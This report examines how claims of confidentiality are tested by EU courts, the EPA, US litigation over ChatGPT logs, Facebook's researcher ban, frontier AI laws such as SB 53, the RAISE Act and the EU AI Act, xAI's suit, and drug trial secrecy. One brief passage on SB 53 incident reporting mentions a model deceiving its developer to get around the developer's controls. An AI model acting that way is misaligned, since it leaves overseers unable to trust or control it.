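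European law puts more weight on having a neutral party examine the withheld information. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a customer known as CK could not get a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. EU data protection law entitled CK to an explanation of the decision. The Austrian data protection authority and a federal court both sided with CK, but Dun & Bradstreet, which had done the check, still provided nothing further. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), CK then went to a court in Vienna, which asked the EU court how detailed the explanation had to be and how to handle trade secrets.

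The Court of Justice of the European Union held that giving a person the algorithm behind a decision is not an adequate explanation, because the person could not understand it. The Court suggested telling the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. The company that made the decision could then explain it without disclosing the formula it most wanted to protect.

The court ruled that a company cannot decide alone to withhold information it believes contains trade secrets. It must give the allegedly protected material to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog, adds that a threat to a trade secret counts in the weighing but does not in principle rule out access. The ruling also went against an Austrian provision that had generally denied people access when a trade secret was at stake.

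This is a good rule for testing a non-disclosure claim, but only a person affected by an automated decision can invoke it, so it doesn't help a researcher who wants to know whether a model is safe. The rule also gives regulators more work, as Mondaq points out, and a regulator without technical staff may still accept the company's account.

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives users of connected products such as cars and smart appliances a right to the data those products generate. A manufacturer that fears for its trade secrets must first try to agree on protective measures with the user. It may refuse outright only in exceptional circumstances, if it can show that serious economic damage is highly likely despite those measures. It has to give its reasons in writing, base them on objective evidence and notify a regulator. The user can then complain to the regulator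 or, if both sides agree, take the dispute to a settlement body. (European courts have asked for similarly specific reasons from drug companies that wanted trial reports kept secret, and separate laws cover what AI developers may withhold.)

The Data Act therefore requires a manufacturer to defend most of the statements behind a refusal, while American FOIA law requires much less.

### How many claims fail when an agency checks?

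American chemical companies have to tell the EPA about new substances, but they can ask it to keep parts of their filings secret. For decades the agency seldom challenged these requests. According to the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, companies asked to keep the chemical's identity secret in about 70% of notices for new chemicals from 1979 to 1982, the programme's first four years. By 1990 the figure was 92%. The group says companies had learned that there was little or no penalty for claiming too much.

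In 2016 Congress required the EPA to check companies' confidentiality claims about chemicals. A company must now justify most claims when it files them. Within 90 days, the EPA must review every claim that the identity of a chemical already on the market is secret, along with at least a quarter of other non-exempt claims. It chooses that quarter by taking every fourth submission that contains such a claim. When it rejects a claim, it gives written reasons. Claims expire after ten years unless the company justifies them again. The first began to expire in mid-2026, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update*.

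In its early reviews, the agency fully approved the companies' confidentiality claims in 523 of 572 cases, according to the first published figures, which the National Law Review reproduced. Approval did not mean that a company had made a good case. The Environmental Defense Fund (2018) had looked through the public files and found that few contained any justification, although the law had required one for 20 months.

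The later record is very different. EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* covers cases received up to April 2025. By then the agency had made final decisions in 10,693 cases. It rejected all the reviewed claims in 3,042 of them and some of the claims in another 1,168, which together make up 39% of the decided cases. In 573 more, the company withdrew its claims before a decision. Over 7,000 cases were still awaiting a decision, despite the 90-day deadline.

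The most recent decisions look harsher still. EPA had published the same totals for October 2024, and subtracting them leaves 464 decisions over the following six months, of which 314, about two thirds, went at least partly against the company. The agency may have become stricter, or it may have reached a batch of weak claims. EPA also sometimes corrects old figures, which could affect the difference. Since 2021 it has counted each chemical in a joint submission as a separate case, so one badly prepared filing can produce many failures.

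A claim can fail even when the information is secret. One of the most common defects the EPA sees is that a company justifies only part of what it has marked as confidential, so some rejections must reflect careless paperwork. But a company with a valuable secret has good reason to fill in the form properly, and some of the companies that did not were presumably claiming secrecy out of habit.

The 39% figure can't be applied to AI developers, because their secrets are different and they make most of their claims without filling out any form. It is still a reason not to assume that confidentiality claims are true, because a large share of these companies' claims failed even though the companies knew an official might read their reasons.

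### What sixty clean checks would prove

The EPA's partial review works because a sample of claims is enough to estimate how many are unjustified. Suppose a developer publishes a risk report with several thousand redactions, and a reviewer with the full text checks 60 of them at random. If all 60 are justified, the reviewer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of all the redactions are unjustified.

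If a share p of the redactions is unjustified, each random pick has a 1 − p chance of being justified, and the chance that all n picks are justified is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 5% and n at 60, that chance is 0.95⁶⁰, so a developer with that many unjustified redactions would pass the test about 4.6% of the time. The largest share consistent with a clean sample at 95% confidence is the value of p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is close to 3 ÷ n, an approximation known as the rule of three. A reviewer therefore needs about 300 clean checks to show, at the same confidence, that less than 1% of the redactions are unjustified.

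If one of the 60 redactions checked is unjustified, the limit rises from about 5% to just under 8%. Far fewer checks are needed to catch a developer that redacts carelessly. If 39% of its redactions were unjustified, the rate at which chemical cases failed, the chance of six clean checks in a row would be about 5%.

The reviewer has to choose the sample, because a developer could pick its most defensible redactions. The EPA takes every fourth submission, which is nearly as good as a random draw as long as no company can arrange its place in the queue. The result is also only as reliable as the judgement of whoever decides what counts as justified.

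The rule doesn't account for how much each redaction matters. If a report has 200 redactions and only one hides the finding that would change readers' minds, a random sample of 60 has a 70% chance of missing it. So a reviewer should also read the redactions in the most important passages, and keep those results separate from the random sample's.

### The ChatGPT logs

Courts have tested a privacy claim more thoroughly in the copyright case against OpenAI than in any other dispute over an AI company's records. The *New York Times* sued in December 2023, and other publishers followed. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs because the logs could show how often it reproduced their articles or drew on them to answer users' questions.

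Much of the early argument was about whether OpenAI had to keep the logs. OpenAI deletes conversations when users ask it to, and in May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to preserve logs that it would otherwise have deleted. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said publicly that OpenAI would fight any demand that compromised its users' privacy. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the continuing duty as of 26 September, as the two sides had agreed. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already preserved. The order therefore reduced the privacy of people who were not part of the case and thought their conversations were gone.

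The publishers first asked for a sample of 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI argued that this would cost too much and proposed 20 million, which the publishers accepted as a start. OpenAI then spent about two and a half months removing identifying details from those conversations, but in October 2025 it declined to hand over the whole set. The two sides dispute whether it had agreed to do so.

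In its 14 November letter to the judge, OpenAI (2025) denied that it was evading anything. It had offered narrower access, in which it would search the logs for runs of words that also appeared in the publishers' articles and make the potentially relevant conversations available. It argued that nearly all the other conversations had nothing to do with the case, and that users had never expected a newspaper's lawyers to read them. The publishers replied that they needed the whole sample, and that a filtered one would leave them dependent on OpenAI's searches.

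Wang had already ruled for the publishers on 7 November. She wrote that OpenAI had "failed to explain" why the protective order in the case and the company's own removal of identifying details did not adequately protect users. She also pointed to a similar case in California, where a judge had directed Anthropic to produce an entire sample of five million records.

OpenAI asked the magistrate judge to reconsider, and she refused. She noted that OpenAI would have had no reason to spend time and money de-identifying the whole sample if it had never meant to produce all of it. OpenAI also appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein. Its December memorandum (OpenAI, 2025) shows that by then it was fighting a second order, which required it to give the same logs to a group of authors.

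Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. According to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026), he found that she had adequately balanced users' privacy against the relevance of the logs. He thought the privacy interest was weaker than in the earlier case about secret wiretaps that OpenAI relied on, because users had given OpenAI their conversations voluntarily and it kept them in the normal course of business. The ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that he also rejected the narrower search. OpenAI had cited no case that required a court to choose the least burdensome form of disclosure. The judges accepted that even conversations without newspaper text could be relevant to OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair.

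A developer can offer a narrower form of access, which in principle is better for privacy, but it has to provide the evidence needed to answer the other side's question. A word-matching search could have found copied articles, but it could not have shown what people generally use ChatGPT for, and so whether ChatGPT competes with newspapers.

Wang probably gave OpenAI's de-identification too much credit, given how well language models can re-identify people. The protective order is the stronger safeguard. According to OpenAI's description of the order's terms, reported by Ars Technica, the publishers may search the conversations but may not copy or print anything not directly relevant to the case. The rulings therefore support showing such logs to people whom a court can punish, but not publishing them.

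The logs that OpenAI delivered in December 2025 were hardly readable because it had used an AI tool to make over 19 billion further redactions, roughly a thousand per conversation. The publishers say Wang called the data "unusable" at a hearing in January. A week later, OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions, a few days before the deadline for gathering evidence. A reviewer would have found the problem in an afternoon by checking a few dozen of the December redactions at random.

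The publishers also say OpenAI replaced about a tenth of the conversations they had selected for the sample, partly because it had kept deleting logs and partly because of processing errors. If they are right, the sample was no longer random, and no calculation based on it can be fully trusted.

OpenAI also said it was withholding logs because it could not easily search them. Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee, swore in May 2025 that the company had no way to search a large set of logs for specific content and would have to build one at great cost. In January 2026 the publishers' lawyers questioned him under oath as the company's representative. Wang found that he was poorly prepared and that objections had obstructed the questioning, so she ordered a second session. The publishers say he then admitted that OpenAI could search its logs, and that it had held 78 million de-identified conversations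 since June 2023.

In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, dating from before it installed a filter to stop protected text being reproduced, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). OpenAI had objected that the additional conversations were incomplete, unrepresentative and drawn from the same body of data as the 20 million. In May it said that the set of 78 million had been available on the inspection machine for over a year. The publishers found this hard to reconcile with OpenAI's long fight against producing the logs.

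The plaintiffs asked for sanctions against OpenAI in July 2026. Among other things, they want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million logs and to find that its logs would have shown substantial copying. American courts can assume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable if a party destroyed it to keep it from an opponent. This power, which no voluntary reviewer has, gives companies a strong incentive to disclose, because they cannot be sure that hiding evidence will leave them better off.

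OpenAI did not immediately respond to the allegations, according to O'Brien and Noveck's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). It has denied wrongdoing in the past. The public court papers omit most of Monaco's testimony, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026). The strongest evidence about whether OpenAI's claim was true is therefore confidential, and outsiders can't easily judge who is right about the testimony.

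The process was slow and expensive, with at least fourteen motions and eleven hearings by the publishers' count. But it separated reasons that OpenAI had presented together. The judges examined the privacy claim and found that existing safeguards addressed it. If the publishers' account is accurate, the claim that searching was impractical failed only when someone who knew the systems had to answer questions under oath.

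### Facebook and the order that did not forbid research

Some refusals are based on a law or an official order, which outsiders can read. In 2021 Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University were studying political advertising on Facebook with Ad Observer, a browser extension that recorded the ads Facebook showed to volunteers who installed it. On 3 August Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts and cut off their access to its archive of political ads.

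Facebook said it had acted to stop unauthorised data collection and protect privacy "in line with our privacy program under the FTC Order" (Fortune, 2021). The company had been under a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, since 2012, with stricter terms after a settlement in 2019. A reader could easily conclude that the order required it to act.

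Two days later, Levine (2021), the FTC official in charge of consumer protection, publicly told Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the suggestion was inaccurate (*Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*). The order did not stop Facebook from "creating exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest", he wrote (quoted in The Hill, *FTC hits Facebook over ‘inaccurate’ explanation for banning researchers*). He added that the FTC would have told the company so if it had kept its promise to get in touch beforehand.

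By then, a Facebook spokesman, Joe Osborne, had already told *Wired* that the order was not the reason for disabling the accounts. He said that the order required Facebook to have a privacy programme and that the researchers had broken the programme's rules. This is a much weaker claim, because Facebook had written those rules and could have made an exception.

The remaining privacy concern was reasonable to raise, because a browser extension could collect information about people who had never agreed to take part. But anyone with the skill could also check this by examining what the extension did. In a letter of 6 August, members of the U.S. Senate (2021) wrote that the researchers and independent experts had confirmed that it collected nothing outside the frame of the advertisement and could not collect personal posts. The senators asked Facebook what evidence it had to the contrary.

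The FTC took two days to correct Facebook's claim about its order, whereas the publishers' dispute with OpenAI had taken years. When a developer says the law prevents disclosure, asking the body that enforces the rule is probably the easiest test available. However, Levine's correction neither restored the researchers' access nor directed Facebook to do so, and the Knight First Amendment Institute, which represented Edelson and McCoy, was left to call on the company to reinstate their accounts.

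## What must an AI developer do by law when it withholds something?

A court can test a refusal only after somebody has sued, and the FTC could correct Facebook only because the company had cited the FTC's own order. Newer laws set out in advance what AI developers may withhold and what they must do in return. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Act's timetable has allowed the European Commission to enforce them since August 2026.

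The two American laws apply to any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Their stricter duties apply to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The EU's strictest duties apply to models that pose a systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk.

### What a developer may leave out

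SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. With each new frontier model, the developer must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), allows redactions necessary to protect the developer's trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law.

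This list does not include cost, and it only partly covers two other reasons that developers commonly give. Users' privacy counts mainly where a privacy statute protects it, and a promise to a supplier counts only if breaking it would also break a law. Martinez, writing for a business law review, notes that developers often license other companies' proprietary information under confidentiality agreements, so they may be unsure how to both honour those agreements and obey the act.

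The list has limited effect because the act requires developers to publish little of the underlying evidence. They can keep their training data, weights, logs and full risk reports private. A developer that leaves an awkward finding out of a summary has not redacted anything, so it need not mark or explain the omission, although it may break a separate ban on misleading statements. The redaction rule also covers only documents that a developer publishes to comply with the act. It probably does not apply to the cuts Anthropic made to METR's assessment of how far AI was speeding up its research, because METR published that document.

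The redaction clause in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is almost identical to California's. The main difference in the text is that New York's act requires the framework to describe the developer's methods "in detail", a phrase that California's act does not contain.

In Europe, the redaction rules are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies can voluntarily sign the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must publish summaries of their framework and model reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove anything that would weaken their safety measures, as well as "sensitive commercial information", a broader category than trade secrets. Meta refused to sign, but companies that don't sign must still show the Commission that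 they meet the Act's requirements.

### Must it give reasons?

In California and New York, a developer that redacts a published document must describe the character of the redaction and justify it in that document, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". This resembles a Vaughn index, except that no opponent challenges the entries and no judge rules on them.

Some exception of this kind is hard to avoid. If a company wrote "method for getting past our filter on biological weapons, section 4", it would tell an attacker that such a method exists and that the company knows it works. But the developer decides when a full explanation would reveal too much, and neither act specifies how much detail is enough. A developer might write "trade secret" beside every gap and argue that it has complied. That argument would be weak, because the acts require a description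 as well as a justification, but someone would have to take the developer to court to settle the question.

The European Code does not require signatories to tell the public why they removed a passage, or even to mark where it was. It relies on the regulator, who gets the full text and can check the cut. American readers do get reasons, though perhaps no official has checked them.

### Who may see the full version

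A developer that redacts a document under SB 53 must keep the unredacted information for five years, but the act does not expressly entitle anyone to read it. The attorney general could still demand it in a lawsuit to enforce the act, or under general investigative powers like those Alabama used to subpoena OpenAI. An expert could then check a random sample of the redactions against the full text.

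The public might never hear about such a check. From January 2027, California must publish yearly reports on safety incidents and on what employees have disclosed, but the act does not require one on redactions. A developer and the attorney general could settle a dispute over a redaction in private.

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. They can't use the redaction clause for these summaries, because it applies only to published documents, but a summary already leaves out a good deal. Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, on a form that requires "a short and plain statement" rather than logs. Most qualifying incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophe. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably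 qualify only if the model had deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls, and in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Under the act, a developer also may not stop staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents from telling the attorney general that they have reasonable cause to believe it has broken the transparency rules, or punish them for doing so. Those who know what was withheld can therefore report that the stated reason for a redaction is false. The RAISE Act has no such protection, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

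New York's RAISE Act, as first enacted in December 2025, had a much stronger rule. It required large developers to make unredacted safety protocols available to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. They also had to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The legislature then dropped both duties when it replaced the text with one closer to California's. The new text lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services make rules, and the office may consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks. Such a requirement could restore part of what the legislature removed, though the act does not say that the copies must be unredacted.

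The EU gives its regulator far more access. Companies that sign the Code agree to give their frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. These copies should be unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions in model reports. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can also demand documents and any further information it needs to check whether a company is complying. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required and the deadline.

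Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model if the documents are not enough or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The Commission therefore does not have to rely on the company's own report, which could be reassuring even if the model is dangerous.

Article 78 requires officials, and the experts who work for them, to protect trade secrets and to request only what they strictly need. A developer can therefore cite trade secrecy to ask the Commission to keep a document confidential, but hardly to refuse to hand it over. The Commission still needs staff who can understand the documents it receives.

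None of these laws gives a journalist or outside researcher a right to the full text, though a separate EU law gives researchers access to some of the data that large online platforms hold.

### What a false claim costs

SB 53 forbids a developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

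The ban probably covers only some false claims about redactions. Suppose a developer says a missing passage describes a method of filtering data, when it describes a failed safety test. The developer has probably misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. Exaggerating the commercial value of a harmless paragraph probably would not mislead the public about that. The attorney general could instead argue that the redaction was not "necessary" and that the document therefore did not comply with the act. The good-faith defence applies only to false statements, so it may not help the developer against that argument.

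New York copied the ban and the defence. It can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Morrison Foerster notes that the limits were $10 million and $30 million before the amendment. Both states reserve these penalties for large developers, so smaller companies that break the redaction rules don't face them, though the rules still apply.

The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the company intentionally or negligently refuses a formal request for information, answers it with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, or denies access for an evaluation. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion, while California's $1 million penalty is 0.002% of revenue. The attorney general could allege several violations, but the total would still be small for a company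 that size. In the United States, bad publicity and private lawsuits are probably greater deterrents.

### xAI's fight over training-data summaries

California has a separate law on training data, AB 2013, which also took effect in January 2026. Developers of any size that offer generative AI to Californians must post a "high-level summary" of the datasets used for any system released since 2022. The summary must address twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the data, roughly how much there is, whether it contains personal information or copyrighted work, when developers collected it and how they cleaned it. The law exempts a few kinds of system, mainly for security, aviation and defence, but no clause lets other developers redact trade secrets.

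Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state on 29 December 2025, three days before the deadline. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The day after suing, xAI posted a short summary of its own, which it said revealed no trade secrets.

xAI's main argument was that forcing it to publish a trade secret amounts to taking its property, because publication destroys the secret's value. The US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property without compensation, and the Supreme Court accepted in 1984, in a case about pesticide data, that a trade secret can be property.

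In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets but found that xAI had relied mostly on abstractions and hypotheticals. In its complaint, xAI conceded that "many AI companies will have overlap in the datasets they use". It did not allege that its own datasets were unique or unusual in size, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way.

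xAI had not identified a specific harm. A company that can't describe a secret in a public complaint without giving it away can ask to file the details under seal, so that only the judge and the other side's lawyers read them.

xAI also argued that the law violates its freedom of speech by forcing it to talk about how it builds its models. Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose a product. The state may compel such speech if this directly advances a substantial public interest and goes no further than necessary. He wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reports. But he also saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this point once there was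 more evidence. He gave less weight to the complaint that the law is too vague, noting that xAI used the supposedly unclear word "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on 18 November 2026. The company argues that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what data to collect. California replies that xAI still has not named a specific secret that it would have to publish. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), and the law remains in effect.

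Rivals could probably learn something from a detailed list of sources, and the experts Hurel and colleagues consulted rated that danger as high. The summaries published so far are much vaguer. Hattingh, of the Institute for Law & AI, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both posted theirs. OpenAI's sorts its data into broad groups, such as public material, partners' data and synthetic data, and says collection began around 2018. That seems unlikely to help a competitor. The EU's template for training-data summaries is more demanding. It requires larger companies to list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. A company that publishes such a list in Europe will find it difficult to convince a Californian judge that naming broad sources would seriously harm it.

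The vagueness also limits how much the law can improve safety. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), from an advocacy group that supports the law, argues that removing certain data is probably the best safeguard against a model that helps people build biological or chemical weapons, and that without transparency about data, the public can't tell whether a developer has done this. That is a good reason to want the information, but a developer could satisfy AB 2013 with a sentence saying it filters out hazardous material, and outsiders would have to take its word for that.

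AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. The state would probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

A victory for xAI would threaten other laws that force companies to publish information, but it might do less damage to laws that make them report to a regulator in confidence. Bernal distinguished the two kinds of law and treated AB 2013 as a duty to speak directly to the public, a kind of duty that American courts tend to examine more strictly.

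### Bills before Congress

Members of the US Congress had made three major proposals on frontier AI by early December 2026, none of which is law. The AI policy publication Transformer compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, which would be the largest change for non-disclosure claims. METR's staff now work inside Anthropic at the company's invitation, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions in what they publish. A government evaluator would have access by statute, so the company could not withdraw it. But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

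Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A developer that refused to show the regulator evidence would risk losing that approval, which would cost it far more than a $1 million penalty.

The FRONTIER Act is the least intrusive of the three. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July with four cosponsors. That version required large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Trahan has since revised it, and the revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards.

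Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes another approach that senators were discussing in September, which would let the commerce secretary request proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A developer would then have to produce evidence of its precautions and could not easily cite secrecy as a reason for having none.

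Transformer reports that none of the three main federal proposals would override stronger state laws. California could therefore still require developers to explain their redactions, while a federal regulator would have the power to inspect the redacted material.

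## What did drug companies' confidentiality claims turn out to protect?

Outsiders can seldom compare what an AI developer withheld with the reason it gave, because the material usually stays secret. This comparison is possible more often in medicine. Drug companies kept their detailed trial reports confidential for decades, until lawsuits, persistent researchers and a policy change at the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses new medicines for the European Union, made some of them public. The EMA has also published figures on how often companies' requests for secrecy are upheld on review.

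### What a clinical study report contains

A company that tests a drug on patients usually writes a journal article of a few pages for doctors and a clinical study report, which can run to thousands of pages, for the regulators who decide whether to approve the drug. The report contains the protocol (the plan written before the trial began), the plan for analysing the results, and tables of what happened to the patients.

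Journal articles leave out much of what is in the study reports. A German institute that assesses medical treatments checked both for twelve basic items, such as how a trial assigned patients to groups and what side effects it found. According to *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency*, the study reports gave complete information on 90% of the items and the journal articles on 46%.

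Companies gave regulators these study reports on the understanding that trade secrets in them would stay secret. *Open data 5 years on* (Doshi and Jefferson, 2016) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) went further and treated nearly the whole report as confidential commercial information. The companies' main commercial worry was that a rival could use a report as a guide to getting its own drug approved. They also cited patient privacy. Both concerns are reasonable for some pages of a report, but companies used them to withhold whole reports.

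### Tamiflu

Before the swine flu pandemic of 2009, the United States had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth of Tamiflu, a flu drug made by the Swiss company Roche. US health officials expected it to save lives and keep people out of hospital. Most claims of these benefits went back to one analysis, published in 2003 with Roche's support, which combined ten of the company's trials. The FDA knew of the same trials, but had concluded that they did not show a reduction in complications and required Roche to say so on the label.

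Researchers working with Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, asked Roche for the full reports of the ten trials in 2009. In December of that year Roche publicly promised "full study reports" within days, but it sent only parts of them, about 3,200 pages. Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar (2012), in *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports*, list the reasons it gave for withholding the rest:

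- October 2009: another group of experts was already doing a similar analysis with Roche's reports.
- December 2009: the reviewers would not sign a confidentiality agreement. It would have bound them to keep all the data secret, along with the existence of the agreement.
- August 2010: Roche had released as much as patient confidentiality, intellectual property and the rules on exclusive use of trial data allowed. It also doubted that some of the reviewers were independent.
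- January and April 2011: the reviewers already had all the detail they needed.
- January 2012: Roche had made the full data available to health authorities around the world.

Roche described harm from disclosure only in its August 2010 answer, and did not say which pages would cause that harm. A protocol contains no patients' records, and Roche never explained why it could not remove personal details from the rest. The claim about health authorities was the easiest to test, because the reviewers could ask one. The EMA told them it did not have full reports for at least 15 Tamiflu trials, apparently because it had never asked for them.

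Roche had some fair points. The reviewers conceded that Roche's request to see their plan of analysis was reasonable, and they sent the plan in December 2010. Its doubts about their independence look better founded in hindsight. Tom Jefferson, one of the leading reviewers, had been a consultant to Roche in the late 1990s, and in 2014 he became an adviser to lawyers in a case about Tamiflu. But a reviewer's bias is a reason to let several groups see the data rather than withhold it from everyone.

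The reviewers eventually bypassed Roche and asked the EMA, which had started releasing study reports on request in November 2010. Doshi and Jefferson applied in January 2011 and within four months had 16 Tamiflu reports, 25,453 pages in all, with no redactions. The agency may have been careless with this first batch, since it made redactions in everything it sent them later, mostly to hide names and patient numbers. Even so, it found almost nothing commercial to protect in pages that Roche had withheld for a year and a half.

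Roche and GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), which makes a similar drug called Relenza, later supplied fuller reports themselves. Jefferson, Jones and colleagues obtained 107 study reports for their 2014 Cochrane review, *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children*, and analysed 46 trials, 20 of them on Tamiflu. They found that in adults Tamiflu shortened the time before symptoms eased from 7 days to 6.3 but had no significant effect on hospital admissions. About one adult in 28 felt sick because of the drug, and one in 22 vomited. Tamiflu seemed to prevent pneumonia in one adult in 100, but nobody had verified those diagnoses, and the five trials in which doctors recorded pneumonia on a fuller form showed no significant benefit.

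The reviewers also measured how much the extra pages mattered. They first rated each trial's risk of bias, the chance that its design had distorted the result, from the shorter core of each report, then rated the trials again from the full reports. Heneghan, Onakpoya and colleagues report in *Neuraminidase inhibitors for influenza* that 34 of the 62 ratings of "low" risk changed to "high", and that no "high" rating improved. The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain because the reviewers did the rating themselves, with a checklist designed for journal articles. But the changes all went against the trials, so Roche was wrong when it said in 2011 that the reviewers needed no more detail.

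The argument about the drug continued after the reports were published. Roche called the review flawed and published a 69-page reply, according to a timeline kept by CEBM, the Oxford centre where several of the reviewers worked. England's chief medical officer rejected the review's findings as not applicable, and other critics pointed out that the trials had enrolled mostly healthy people with mild illness, so they provided little evidence about severe flu. In 2015, another team reanalysed Roche's data on individual patients, counting only adults with laboratory-confirmed flu. LSHTM's *Study suggests Tamiflu reduces length of symptoms, complications, and hospital admissions* reports that in this group symptoms lasted 98 hours with the drug and 123 without it.

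The critics may be right about severe flu. But by then both sides were arguing about which patients to count and which kinds of study to trust, and anyone with the data could check their calculations. In 2009, governments had been buying the drug based on an analysis that outsiders could not check.

### Study 329

Tamiflu's reviewers mostly lacked documents, but for the antidepressant paroxetine, sold as Paxil or Seroxat, doctors had a published article that misdescribed the trial. In that trial, known as Study 329, SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, compared paroxetine with a placebo and an older drug, imipramine, in 275 adolescents with depression. The article, published in a psychiatric journal in 2001, concluded that paroxetine was safe and effective for teenagers.

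Company documents disclosed in litigation showed that a medical communications firm had written the article. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, the firm's writer worked from a summary of the company's final study report, with limited input from the academics named as authors. The company then sent the article to doctors who prescribed paroxetine to adolescents, a use that regulators had not approved. New York's attorney general sued GSK in 2004, alleging that it had suppressed and misreported trial data. GSK agreed that year to post details of all its trials online.

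*Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury et al., 2015) reanalysed the original data. According to the medical news site MDedge, average scores on a standard depression scale fell by 10.7 points with paroxetine, 9.0 with imipramine and 9.1 with the placebo. Chance could easily explain differences of that size (P = 0.20). Neither drug did better than the placebo on any outcome that the researchers had chosen in advance, and both did more harm.

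The psychiatric harms had been hard to see because of the labels. The original analysis had filed some suicidal behaviour under milder headings such as "mood lability". Le Noury's group discovered this by reading the case report forms, on which doctors had recorded what happened to each patient. They had these forms for only 34% of the participants, according to *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD) within the Context of the Trial Reporting*, so they may have missed other mislabelled events. (The next section deals with how researchers get access to records about individual patients.)

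A reader could have checked every sum in the company's tables and still missed the problem, because someone had misclassified the events before counting them. An AI developer's count of safety incidents could contain the same kind of error. A reviewer who sees the totals but not a sample of the underlying logs has to trust the developer's labels.

The journal has never retracted the 2001 article. It added an expression of concern in 2025, shortly after a lawyer sued its owner and its publisher. By then other papers had cited the article 451 times, some of them favourably, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). A judge has since dismissed the suit (Retraction Watch, *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’*, 2026).

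### What companies removed from their trial plans

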